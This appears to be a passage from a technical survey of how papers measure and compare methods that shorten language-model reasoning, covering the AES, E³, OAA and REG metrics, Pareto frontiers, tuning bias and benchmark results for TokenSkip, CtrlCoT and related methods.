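Han and colleagues leave out the parameter count and divide accuracy by their recalculated length. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, their method EDIT has 1.8 times the accuracy per token of ordinary prompting with the usual token count, and 4.8 times with the recalculated length. The second ratio is larger because wrong answers increase the recalculated length as well as lowering accuracy.

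### The Accuracy-Efficiency Score

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, measure both changes relative to the unmodified model:

ΔL = (T₀ − T) / T₀

ΔA = (A − A₀) / A₀

The Accuracy-Efficiency Score (AES) is then

- ΔL + 3·ΔA if accuracy rises or stays the same
- ΔL − 5·|ΔA| if accuracy falls

The unmodified model scores 0. The default weights are 1 for length, 3 for accuracy gains and 5 for accuracy losses. Luo and colleagues weight losses more heavily to discourage methods that give up accuracy, and *Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes this as a practical preference. Neither paper derives the specific values.

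Xia and colleagues' results for TokenSkip show how much AES depends on the weight given to accuracy loss. The table applies AES to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where the unmodified model scored 86.2% with 213.17 tokens. At γ = 0.6, for example, the score with the default weight of 5 is 0.393 − 5 × 0.059, or about 0.097.

| Target ratio γ | Tokens saved | Relative accuracy loss | AES, loss weight 1 | AES, loss weight 5 | AES, loss weight 10 |
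|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.1% | 0.1% | 0.070 | 0.065 | **0.060** |
| 0.8 | 20.3% | 2.2% | 0.181 | 0.093 | −0.017 |
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 4.3% | 0.253 | 0.081 | −0.133 |
| 0.6 | 39.3% | 5.9% | 0.334 | **0.097** | −0.199 |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 9.3% | **0.377** | 0.006 | −0.458 |

All three columns use the same data, but the best γ moves from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.9. It changes from 0.5 to 0.6 at a loss weight of about 2.3, to 0.8 at about 5.1, and to 0.9 at about 6.3. The default weight of 5 is just below the second of these, so one more wrong answer out of 1,319 at γ = 0.6 would almost erase its lead over 0.8. Sampling error is much larger than the effect of one wrong answer. If the errors in the two accuracies are independent, the AES of 0.097 has a standard error of about 0.08.

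No loss weight makes γ = 0.7 the best choice, although no other setting beats it on both accuracy and tokens. On a plot of accuracy against tokens, it lies slightly below the straight line between 0.6 and 0.8, so a score that adds up weighted changes always ranks one of those two settings above it. It could still be a sensible choice for a user who wants about 150 tokens per question.

The gain weight can also decide a ranking. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in several ways. The unmodified model averaged 65.0% accuracy with 6,612 tokens over four benchmarks. Training with a plain length penalty gave 64.6% with 4,747 tokens, for an AES of 0.25. Reinforcement learning without any length control gave 68.1% with 6,061 tokens, for an AES of 0.23. If gains counted as much as losses, the model trained without length control would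 score 0.32 and rank higher. The ranking reverses at a gain weight of about 3.5.

Peng and colleagues average accuracy and token counts over the benchmarks and compute one AES from those averages, while Luo and colleagues compute an AES for each benchmark and average the scores. The length-penalty model would score 0.38 instead of 0.25 under Luo and colleagues' method.

### Reading an AES

AES can be positive even when accuracy falls. With the default weights, the score stays positive as long as the relative loss of accuracy is less than a fifth of the token saving, so a method that saves 75% of the tokens can lose almost 15% of its correct answers. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) and *Beyond Token Length* both describe a positive score as shorter output with accuracy maintained or improved. Yet on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the 7-billion-parameter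 *ShorterBetter* model scores +0.37 even though its accuracy fell from 68.3% to 63.1%.

When baseline accuracy is low, a few extra correct answers can also account for most of the score. The same model went from 36.7% to 53.3% on AIME, which is five more correct answers out of 30. Its AES there is 1.89, of which 1.36 comes from the accuracy term. Each extra correct answer adds 0.27, as much as removing 27% of the tokens.

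AES measures change from a particular baseline, so scores with different baselines don't show which model is better. Yi and colleagues also tested the published O1-Pruner model, which started from Marco-o1, a weaker model than their own baseline. O1-Pruner solved 6.7% of the AIME problems, the same as Marco-o1, with 28% fewer tokens, so its AES is +0.28. Their own starting model solved 36.7% but has an AES of 0 because it is the baseline.

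The January 2025 version of Luo and colleagues' paper misapplies the formula wherever accuracy fell. On GSM8K, a prompt asking Marco-o1 to solve problems quickly lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 81.7% and tokens from 530 to 447. The formula gives −0.26, but the printed score is +0.41, which results from multiplying the accuracy loss by 3, the weight for gains, and adding it instead of subtracting it. The other entries with lower accuracy fit the same mistake. O1-Pruner's own scores are unaffected because its accuracy rose on every benchmark, but some competing methods' scores are much too high. The prompt's printed score on GSM8K, for example, is almost level with O1-Pruner's 0.43.

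### The E³-Score

Huang and colleagues designed the Efficiency–Effectiveness Equilibrium Score, or E³, to avoid the weaknesses they saw in ACU and AES. They fairly object that AES depends on hand-picked weights. Their other objection, that AES is discontinuous, is not quite right, because both lines of its formula give ΔL when accuracy is unchanged, so only the slope changes abruptly there.

E³ starts from two ratios:

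r_acc = [A / (1 − A)] / [A₀ / (1 − A₀)]

r_tok = T₀ / T

The first compares the odds of a right answer after and before shortening. Odds grow quickly near 100%, so the score gives more credit for going from 96% to 98% (which roughly doubles them) than from 50% to 52%. The second is 2 if the method halves the tokens. E³ combines them as

E³ = 1 / (w/r_acc + (1 − w)/r_tok)

with the weight w set to the baseline accuracy A₀. The unmodified model scores 1.

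This is a weighted harmonic mean, so a low value in either ratio lowers the score sharply. Huang and colleagues chose it so that large token savings couldn't fully make up for lost accuracy. They set w = A₀ to give accuracy more weight when the model is already strong, and to avoid adding another parameter to tune.

AES and E³ disagree about TokenSkip on Qwen2.5-7B. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K test, accuracy fell from 90.60% to 88.63% and tokens from 292.86 to 214.91. For AES, this is a 26.6% saving minus five times a 2.2% loss, or about +0.16, an improvement. For E³, the odds of a right answer fell from 9.64 to 7.80, so r_acc is 0.81, while r_tok is 1.36. The score is

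1 / (0.906/0.81 + 0.094/1.36) = 0.84

which is below the unmodified model's 1. AES would agree that the change was for the worse only if its loss weight were above about 12.

The next table compares the scores on five of Huang and colleagues' results. LogiQA contains questions from logic examinations. The unmodified model's accuracy per token is set to 1.

| Result | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy per token | AES | E³ |
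|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSkip, Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 90.6% to 88.6% | 293 to 215 | 1.33 | +0.16 | 0.84 |
| Chain of Draft, Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 90.6% to 64.8% | 293 to 46 | 4.56 | −0.58 | 0.21 |
| Chain of Draft, Llama 1B, MATH-500 | 13.0% to 2.8% | 701 to 246 | 0.61 | −3.27 | 1.02 |
| Chain of Draft, Llama 1B, LogiQA | 14.3% to 8.6% | 461 to 106 | 2.62 | −1.22 | 2.22 |
| TokenSkip, Llama 1B, LogiQA | 14.3% to 27.2% | 461 to 263 | 3.34 | +3.14 | 1.81 |

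E³ works badly for the weak model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama. On MATH-500, Chain of Draft cut that model's right answers from 65 to 14, yet its E³ of 1.02 counts as a slight improvement. On LogiQA, Chain of Draft has a higher E³ than TokenSkip, even though Chain of Draft lost two fifths of the right answers and TokenSkip nearly doubled them.

The choice of w causes this. When baseline accuracy is 13%, accuracy has a weight of 0.13 and token savings 0.87. However many tokens a method saves, E³ can't exceed r_acc/A₀, so it can be above 1 only if r_acc is greater than A₀. For a score above 1, the Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K must stay above about 89.7%, less than one point below the baseline. The Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 could fall from 13% to 2% and a score above 1 would still be possible.

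The score therefore still includes the preference when the weight is tied to the baseline, and the preference becomes very strict for strong models and very lenient for weak ones. With a fixed weight of 0.5, Chain of Draft would score 0.36 on MATH-500, but TokenSkip's score for Qwen2.5-7B would rise from 0.84 to 1.02.

The harmonic mean is also a choice. In the general formula,

E³ = (w·r_acc^ρ + (1 − w)·r_tok^ρ)^(1/ρ)

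it corresponds to ρ = −1, and ρ = 1 gives the ordinary weighted average. Huang and colleagues prove that changing ρ by one unit changes the logarithm of the score by at most D²/8, where D is the logarithm of r_acc/r_tok. This guarantees stability when the two ratios are close. For TokenSkip on Qwen2.5-7B, the score stays between 0.83 and 0.86 for ρ = −2, −1 and 1. For Chain of Draft on MATH-500, where the ratios are far apart, the same three values of ρ give 0.53, 1.02 and 2.50.

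### Accuracy within a token limit

ACU, AES and E³ all use mean token counts, so they ignore which answers were long. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, propose a measure that uses the length of each answer. Overthinking-adjusted accuracy, or OAA, is the share of n questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than t thinking tokens:

OAAₜ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ · [Lᵢ < t]

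Here cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Lᵢ is the number of thinking tokens, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

A single limit t would be hard to choose. If it is very low, most reasoning models score 0, and if it is very high, the measure is just accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore average OAA over all limits from 0 to a maximum t_max. This is the area under the OAA curve, divided by t_max to put it on the same scale as accuracy. It simplifies to

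area = (1/n) Σ cᵢ · max(0, 1 − Lᵢ/t_max)

With t_max = 1,000, a correct answer scores 0.9 if it took 100 tokens, 0.4 if it took 600, and 0 if it took 1,000 or more. This score has the same form as the training reward 1 − αL for correct answers, with α = 1/t_max and a floor at 0. Choosing t_max therefore sets the length penalty.

Aggarwal and colleagues set t_max to 1,000 for a collection of simple questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre. With this setting, long thinking sharply lowers the score. Qwen3-8B answered 98.1% of the questions correctly in thinking mode, but it used 1,588 thinking tokens on average and its area was 16.3 out of 100. With thinking turned off, its accuracy fell to 95.9% but its area rose to 95.8. GPT-OSS-120B, which used 154 thinking tokens, had an accuracy of 97.1% and an area of 83.3.

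With a 1,000-token maximum, a right answer that takes 1,001 tokens scores the same as a wrong one. If the maximum were 10,000, Qwen3-8B's area in thinking mode would probably be above 80.

To discourage models from thinking too little, Aggarwal and colleagues combine the area with accuracy on a set of hard problems, where length doesn't count. They use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two numbers, and *Think Right* (2025) uses the same measure. Qwen3-8B gets 24.3 in thinking mode and 24.5 with thinking off. In thinking mode, it has an area of 16.3 on the simple questions and solves 47.7% of the hard ones. With thinking off, it has an area of 95.8 and solves 14.0%. Thinking mode is therefore better for users with mostly hard questions, and turning it off is better for those with mostly simple ones, but the F1 scores don't show this difference.

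*Correct, Concise and Complete* adapts the area to harder benchmarks by setting t_max to the unmodified model's mean length on each one. Correct answers longer than that mean add nothing to the score, so if the mean is 8,000 tokens, cutting a difficult proof from 20,000 tokens to 12,000 doesn't change it.

The area can fall when a model's answers get shorter on average and no less accurate. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly in 1,000 and 9,000 tokens, so t_max is 5,000. The answers score 0.8 and 0, and the area is 0.4. If training changes the lengths to 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, the mean length falls from 5,000 to 4,000, but the area also falls, to 0.3.

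Something like this may have happened to the paper's 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. After training, its accuracy rose slightly from 50.3% to 50.7% and its responses shortened from 6,272 tokens to 4,612, yet the reported area fell from 62.1 to 59.7. This explanation is uncertain because the reported areas can't come from the printed formula. Under that formula, a correct answer scores at most 1, so the area can't exceed the accuracy, but the model's reported area before training was 62.1 and its accuracy was 50.3%.

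Publishing the whole OAA curve avoids having to choose t_max. Han and colleagues similarly plot accuracy against a fixed token budget, so readers can look up the accuracy at the budget that matters to them.

### What a weight implies

In TokenSkip's results for Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy per token is highest at γ = 0.5, default AES at 0.6 and E³ at 0.9. Which of these is right depends on how much a mistake matters to the user, so it can't be determined from the measurements alone.

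For AES, that cost can be worked out. Suppose a wrong answer costs a user c and each token costs p. Shortening then saves p(T₀ − T) per question and loses c(A₀ − A). Dividing by the original token bill, pT₀, gives

ΔL − (cA₀ / pT₀) · |ΔA|

This is AES with a loss weight of cA₀/pT₀. For the Llama model on GSM8K, the default loss weight of 5 implies that a wrong answer costs 5.8 times as much as an average trace, or about 6 cents at $50 per million output tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra. For a model that averages 20,000 tokens and answers half the questions correctly, the same weight implies a cost of $10. So the default weights imply different preferences on different benchmarks. This calculation also gives equal weight to gaining and losing a right answer, so weights of 3 for gains and 5 for losses make sense only for a user who minds new errors more than old ones.

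Six cents may be too much for a homework helper and is far too little for a program that checks drug doses. A developer who knows the intended use can set the weight to suit it and use the score to choose a coefficient. A researcher comparing methods for unknown users can't do this, and should instead state the weights and show how the ranking changes when they vary. Reporting that γ = 0.6 has the highest AES for loss weights between 2.3 and 5.1 is more informative than reporting a score of 0.097.

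The two measurements behind a combined score should also be reported. Guan and colleagues separately report the accuracy lost by reasoning too long and the share of tokens that come after accuracy peaks. In their tests of six models, a larger share of these excess tokens did not necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy, which a combined score would not have shown.

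## Comparing methods that were tuned with different coefficients

Many papers report one operating point per method and rank the methods by it. A method set to remove a tenth of the tokens will usually keep more accuracy than one set to remove half, even if it is worse at choosing what to remove. A combined score can rank the two operating points, but it can't correct for the different coefficients that produced them.

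Researchers often choose coefficients differently for their own method and for competing ones. They may take a competing method's coefficient from its original paper, where it suited a different model, but try several values for their own. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) plots its own method as a path through successive training checkpoints and each competing method as a single point, so readers see many possible trade-offs for its method but only one for each of the others.

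Higher accuracy with fewer tokens at one setting doesn't settle which method is better. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the paper's method scored 42.3% with 2,023 tokens. Two other methods, PEAR and ETR, scored 41.8% with 4,240 tokens and 42.2% with 4,566. But PEAR and ETR had shortened the output by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4. Accuracy often changes little at such light settings, so a stronger setting might have brought either method much closer to 2,000 tokens at the same accuracy.

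The coefficient is a poor predictor of how much a method shortens outputs. In *How Far Are We from Optimal Reasoning Efficiency?*, Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with different token caps, then let the trained models write up to 32,000 tokens. Outputs averaged 18,316 tokens with a cap of about 1,000, 9,728 with 2,000, 6,584 with 4,000 and 8,100 with 8,000. The tightest cap produced the longest outputs, well above the original model's average of 11,922.

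### A ranking that reverses

Xia and colleagues compared TokenSkip with a prompt that asks the unmodified model to cut a given share of its words. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, at a target ratio of 0.5, prompting scored 83.7% with an average of 188.82 tokens, and TokenSkip scored 78.2% with 113.05. Because the outputs differed in length despite the shared target, the 5.5-point gap doesn't show that prompting is better at equal length.

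TokenSkip's other settings show how it does at the longer length. It scored 84.3% with 169.89 tokens at γ = 0.8, and 86.1% with 198.01 at γ = 0.9. The prompt's 188.82 tokens lie 67% of the way from the shorter length to the longer one, so linear interpolation gives

84.3 + 0.67 × (86.1 − 84.3) ≈ 85.5

At equal length, TokenSkip is therefore about 1.8 points ahead. The table repeats the calculation for the other prompts.

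| Target ratio | Prompting | TokenSkip at the same target | TokenSkip at the prompt's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 84.1%, 226 tokens | 86.1%, 198 tokens | Beyond its longest output |
| 0.7 | 84.9%, 209 tokens | 82.5%, 150 tokens | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | 83.7%, 189 tokens | 78.2%, 113 tokens | 85.5% |

Which method is more accurate varies from row to row when they are compared at the same target, but TokenSkip is more accurate at the same length in both rows where that comparison is possible. In the 0.9 row, the comparison requires no interpolation because TokenSkip's outputs were both shorter and more accurate.

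The same data also allow a comparison at equal accuracy. TokenSkip's curve reaches 83.7% at about 163 tokens, 14% fewer than the prompt needed.

If the errors are independent, TokenSkip's 1.8-point lead has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The results rule out a large advantage for prompting at 189 tokens, but they are only weak evidence that TokenSkip is better.

### What interpolation assumes

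Interpolation relies on the assumption that a setting between two tested ones would land near the straight line between them. With TokenSkip, a user can get an average result on that line without an intermediate setting, by mixing the two tested ones. For example, using γ = 0.9 for a random two thirds of the questions and γ = 0.8 for the rest gives a mean of about 189 tokens and an expected accuracy of 85.5%. This works for any method whose coefficient can change from one question to the next, including prompts and stopping thresholds. For a length penalty, it would require keeping two trained models and dividing the questions between them.

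A single intermediate setting may fall above or below the straight line between two measured settings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model learned only a few effort levels in training, but that other values within a certain range also gave intermediate lengths. Accuracy on hard reasoning tasks rose steadily with effort, with the largest gains at low to middle settings. Because the curve flattens, a straight line between two settings slightly underestimates the accuracy between them.

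With length penalties, a straight line between two tested settings can be badly wrong. *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that raising one penalty's coefficient from 0.004 to 0.005 lowered average accuracy from 54.8% to 22.5%. A line between those two points passes through 40%, but a model trained at 0.0045 might have stayed near 55% or collapsed.

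Interpolation also works only within the tested range. Extending TokenSkip's line below 113 tokens would be unreliable, because there is evidence that its control over length fails at lower target ratios.

### Unequal tuning

That collapse appeared in a coefficient sweep, where researchers run each method at several settings. The sweep tested CANON-Eff, which splits each group of answers into a longer and a shorter half and gives the longer half's rewards a slightly lower weight, α, when comparing the two. All the methods started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

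| Method | Coefficients tried |
|---|---|
| CANON-Eff | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.88, 0.96 |
| Added length penalty, similar to O1-Pruner's | 0.001, 0.004, 0.005, 0.1 |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Token cap | 1,024, 2,048 |

CANON-Eff had the most settings. The table lists four for the added penalty, but probably only two gave usable models, because it had already collapsed at 0.005 and 0.1 is 20 times as strong. Values such as 0.002 and 0.003 might have filled gaps in its curve.

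CANON-Eff used modestly fewer tokens than two other methods at nearly equal accuracy. At α = 0.96, it scored 56.2% with 822 tokens, 5% fewer than the 869 used with the added penalty, which also scored 56.2%. Arora and Zanette's reward gave much shorter outputs, so the researchers trained another CANON-Eff model at α = 0.88 for a fairer comparison. This model scored 53.6% with 577 tokens, compared with 53.9% with 710 for Arora and Zanette's reward, a saving of 19%.

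Choosing a method's coefficient on the test questions gives it a further advantage over a method tested at only one setting. Suppose five settings of a method are equally accurate, and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error s. The highest of the five measurements will on average be about 1.16s above the true accuracy, or 2.6 points on MATH-500 when accuracy is near 50%. The real bias is smaller because all five settings are tested on the same questions, which makes their errors partly correlated. However, many reported gains are also smaller than 2.6 points.

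MIST may have benefited a little from this kind of selection. Zhao and colleagues tried necessity weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on GSM8K and used the best, 0.6, in all their main experiments. They don't mention using separate validation questions to choose it. But accuracy was stable across the four weights, so the choice probably explains little of MIST's lead over TokenSkip.

### Matching strength, length or accuracy

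One remedy is to compare settings that are meant to shorten the reasoning by similar amounts. Fan and colleagues grouped their results for CtrlCoT and competing methods into three levels of shortening. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, CtrlCoT and TokenSkip happened to use almost the same number of tokens at the medium level. CtrlCoT scored 87.7% with 171 tokens, and TokenSkip scored 86.4% with 172.

At the strong level on MATH-500, CtrlCoT scored 58.0% with 226 tokens and TokenSkip scored 50.4% with 326. Interpolating between CtrlCoT's medium and light settings gives about 63% at 326 tokens, so its lead at equal length would be about 13 points, rather than the 7.6 points measured at different lengths. This estimate is rough because the medium and light settings are 160 tokens apart.

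Comparing methods at the same number of generated tokens avoids relying on their coefficient labels, but the result holds only at that length. It also excludes any method that can't reach that length. For example, Fan and colleagues dropped the prompt that asks for fewer words from their later comparisons because it shortened the output so little.

The alternative is to compare token counts at similar accuracy. *OckBench* (2025) does this for whole models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its "max" setting scored 82.5% with 83,600 tokens, about 26 times as many as GPT-5.4 at "medium", which scored 82.0% with 3,200.

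That ratio depends heavily on DeepSeek's effort setting. Near the top of a model's curve, many extra tokens may add only a fraction of a point, so a lower setting might have scored almost as well with far fewer tokens. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 used nearly three times as many tokens at "xhigh" as at "medium", with some gain in accuracy.

### Pareto frontiers

A Pareto frontier contains every operating point that no other point beats. It can include methods that produce outputs of very different lengths, such as the prompt that Fan and colleagues set aside. The table applies this definition to their results for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH-500.

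| Method and strength | Tokens | Accuracy | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtrlCoT, strong | 271 | 66.6% | Yes |
| CtrlCoT, medium | 319 | 69.2% | Yes |
| TokenSkip, strong | 346 | 59.4% | No |
| TokenSkip, medium | 398 | 63.8% | No |
| CtrlCoT, light | 408 | 72.4% | Yes |
| TokenSkip, light | 442 | 71.0% | No |
| Prompt asking for fewer words, strong | 524 | 76.6% | Yes |
| Unmodified model | 584 | 75.8% | No |

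All the frontier points below 500 tokens come from CtrlCoT. The prompt is the only shortening method in the table that keeps the model's full accuracy, so a comparison without it would have omitted the method that a user who can't accept more errors would choose.

A setting is left off the frontier whether it falls short by a little or a lot. The unmodified model is off it because the model answered four more of the 500 questions correctly with the prompt, which could easily be chance. TokenSkip's strong setting is off it by more than seven points. Unequal tuning distorts frontiers too, because a method tested at more settings has more chances to land on the frontier by luck.

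### Areas, gaps and averages

Some papers reduce the whole curve to one number. *SwiReasoning* (2025), whose method alternates between written reasoning and continuous vectors, reports that the area under the curve of accuracy against token budget rose by up to 213% on individual benchmarks. The larger average gains came on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, where many questions can be answered from a partial trace. On the AIME problems, the efficiency gains were smaller, but accuracy without a token limit rose more. An area computed over small budgets therefore reflects little of the improvement on hard problems.

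Gao and colleagues measure the distance from a frontier instead. They cut each trace at a budget of L tokens, make the model answer from what it has written, and call the resulting accuracy J(L). They did this for many models fine-tuned from the same starting point, with different caps, length rewards and other training methods. Their frontier F(L) is the highest accuracy that any of those models reached at budget L. The reasoning efficiency gap, or REG, adds up a model's shortfall over all budgets:

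REG = Σ [F(L) − J(L)], for L from 1 to L_max

If a model trails the frontier by 10 percentage points at every budget up to 16,000 tokens, its REG is 0.1 × 16,000 = 1,600. If neither accuracy curve falls as the budget grows, REG also equals the average number of extra tokens the model needs to reach each level of accuracy.

The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks for models based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model trained only for correctness had an REG of 1,182, or about 7 points per budget, and the last column compares each REG with that value.

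| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Change in REG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 10,809 | – |
| Cap of about 1,000 | 32.1% | 1,248 | +90% |
| Cap of about 4,000 | 43.4% | 3,317 | −28% |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 48.4% | 8,264 | −33% |
| O1-Pruner's reward | 48.4% | 6,237 | −56% |
| REO-RL | 48.8% | 6,874 | −58% |

REG penalises the tightest cap for its lost accuracy and gives the correctness-only model no credit for accuracy it reaches only after many tokens. REO-RL, Gao and colleagues' method, has the lowest REG in the table, but it has an advantage on this measure because it trains the model on rewards at five token budgets chosen to approximate the area under the same curve. Its lead over O1-Pruner's reward is also small.

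REG is measured against a frontier built only from models that Gao and colleagues trained, so the best achievable curve may be higher, and adding one better model would raise every other model's REG. The conference abstract of *How Far Are We from Optimal Reasoning Efficiency?* reports reductions in REG of 74.5% and 64.2% for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, while the fuller version reports 57.6% and 55.9% for the main variant of REO-RL. The fuller version adds a fourth benchmark, but excluding it gives about 59% and 55%, so the frontier, the trained models or the reported variant must also have changed.

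REG also depends on the range of token budgets included in the sum. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy with up to 32,000 tokens but summed REG only up to 16,000. On AIME 2025, REO-RL reduced Qwen3-8B's REG by 68%, but the model's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 59.0%. The original model averaged 17,683 tokens on this benchmark, so many of its answers came after the 16,000-token cutoff.

Averaging over a fixed set of target ratios, as Zhao and colleagues did for MIST and competing methods, is simpler and keeps a method from winning because of one well-chosen setting. But equal targets produced unequal savings. On MMLU-Pro with Llama-3.1-8B, MIST lost 1.0% of its accuracy and saved 3.4% of the tokens, while scoring tokens by surprise lost 3.7% and saved 6.9%. We can't tell from these averages which scorer would do better at the same length. The target ratios also differed between mathematics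 (0.5–0.9) and the general benchmarks (0.6–0.9), so the averages for the two aren't comparable.

### OTBench and the best possible stopping points

All these comparisons measure methods against each other or against full reasoning. Guan and colleagues instead built OTBench to estimate how well a method that only decides when to stop reasoning could do. It covers six models: GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 thinking models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen at 7, 14 and 32 billion. Its 963 questions come from three years of AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

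They used a procedure called step-wise truncation probing:

1. Each model wrote 16 traces for every question, for a total of 92,448 traces.
2. A program divided each trace at blank lines and merged the pieces into steps of about 256 tokens.
3. At the start of the trace and after every step, the program ended the thinking phase and had the model write 16 answers.
4. The share of right answers gave the accuracy at that point.

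The peak is the earliest point with the highest accuracy. The table shows the results, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | Thinking tokens | Share after the peak | Points lost after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 67.2% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 94.6% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.2% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.4 |
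| Average | 71.8% | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.0 |

The average share after the peak ranged from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for the larger Qwen3 model. Two attempts by the same model at the same question differed in this share by 20 percentage points on average, so no single stopping point suits every attempt at a question.

These figures are probably too high, because with only a few answers at each point, an early point can reach the maximum by luck. When Guan and colleagues used 4 of the 16 answers, the average share after the peak was 74.7%. It fell to 69.1% with 8 answers, 66.2% with 12 and 64.3% with all 16, and more answers would presumably lower it further.

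They then used the measurements to find the best possible curve for each of three strategies. For an average budget of B tokens, the curve is

F(B) = highest average accuracy of any allowed set of stopping points whose average length is at most B

Routing gives each question either no thinking or full thinking. A cap can be any length and can differ between questions, but all 16 traces for a question share the same cap. Early exit can stop each trace at a different point. The table gives budgets as a percentage of the tokens used in full reasoning, which scored 72.3% when measured with repeated answers.

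| Strategy | Budget that matches full reasoning | Highest accuracy | Budget that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | 73% | 94.2% |
| Caps | 35.0% | 76% | 87.2% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | 81% | 58.6% |

The order of the strategies follows from their definitions. Routing is equivalent to choosing between a cap of zero and a very high cap for each question, and early exit can stop wherever a cap would, so each more flexible strategy can raise the curve but not lower it. In the measurements, choosing a cap for each question roughly halves the budget that routing needs, and choosing a stopping point for each trace more than halves it again.

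No deployed method could match these curves, because their stopping points are chosen using knowledge of which answers are correct. Questions the model can't solve use no tokens, and a trace is stopped just before it goes wrong. The 35.0% figure also doesn't apply to an ordinary cap shared by all questions.

The curves are probably higher than a method could achieve even if it knew the model's true accuracy at every point, because they use the same 16 answers to choose a stopping point and to score it. If a model had a 50% chance of being right at each of 20 points in a trace, the point with the most correct answers would typically score above 70%. Early exit benefits most from this bias because it chooses a stopping point separately for each trace. Using eight of the answers to choose the point and the other eight to score it would remove the bias.

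Guan and colleagues tested one public method for each strategy. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question how accurate the model will be with and without thinking. Predictive Scheduling predicts a token budget for each question. ThinkBrake is the early-exit rule that compares the end-of-thinking marker with its most likely alternative. They varied each method's coefficient to get a curve. On held-out questions, all three curves fell below the best possible curve for their strategy.

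Part of the shortfall may come from how they adapted the methods. ThinkBrake normally checks after every sentence, but here it could stop only at the ends of much longer steps. Predictive Scheduling was trained to predict the average position of the peak, which isn't necessarily the cap that gives the best trade-off. However, the token counts leave out the computation needed for each method's signal, which makes all three look more efficient than they are.

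### A procedure for a fair comparison

OTBench tests only stopping rules, but the same precautions apply to any shortening method:

1. Use the same model, training questions and token cap for every method, and the same prompt apart from any instruction that a method itself requires.
2. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets, and keep all the traces for a question in the same set.
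3. Give every method the same number of coefficient values and similar computing time for tuning. Add values where needed, so that the curves cover the same range of realised tokens.
4. Include cheap baselines, such as "Be concise", and tune them too.
5. Choose coefficients on the validation questions by a rule fixed in advance, such as the most accurate setting that averages under 200 tokens. Run the test questions only after that.
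6. Plot accuracy against realised tokens for every setting, including those that failed, and report unfinished answers separately.
7. Put error bars on the curves and on the differences between them.

The shared cap in step 1 can affect the results more than the choice of method. *DRP* (2025) found that models sometimes repeat the same text on hard problems until they reach the token limit. Without a cutoff at 12,000 tokens, these loops raised average token use by up to five times. The same method would therefore look far more efficient when tested with the cutoff than without it.

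For step 7, researchers can resample the test questions:

1. Draw as many questions as the test set contains, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Recalculate both methods' curves from those questions.
3. Read both curves at the same token count, interpolating if necessary, and subtract one accuracy from the other.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences forms the confidence interval.

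Each draw uses the same questions for both methods, and this pairing usually narrows the interval. Guan and colleagues used 10,000 such draws for their intervals and also resampled the traces within each question. Computing the interval at several token counts shows where each method is better and where there isn't enough data to tell.

Resampling doesn't capture differences between training runs, which matter most for reinforcement learning. Comparing four reward designs at five coefficients, with three training runs each, takes 60 runs. Researchers who can't do that many could compare two designs at four coefficients with two runs each, which takes 16 runs and still gives each design a curve.

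## What side-by-side tests of the methods found

*EffiReason-Bench*, by Huang and colleagues, is the broadest test of different families of methods on the same models and questions. It tests each method at only one strength per model and dataset, so it doesn't show how a method's results change with strength.

### Six methods on six models

Huang and colleagues compared full step-by-step reasoning with six shortening methods on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-Instruct models with 1, 8 and 70 billion. They trained O1-Pruner and TokenSkip on each dataset's full training set and ran the other four methods without training. O1-Pruner ran out of memory on the two largest models, even with four 80-gigabyte graphics cards. The table shows accuracy and mean output tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

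| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 90.6%, 293 | 75.0%, 579 | 80.0%, 286 | 51.9%, 472 |
| Chain of Draft | 64.8%, 46 | 14.8%, 145 | 82.5%, 8 | 49.8%, 27 |
| Sketch-of-Thought | 72.0%, 104 | 56.8%, 329 | 78.4%, 16 | 53.5%, 84 |
| Skeleton-of-Thought | 70.1%, 110 | 46.2%, 158 | 72.4%, 48 | 46.5%, 91 |
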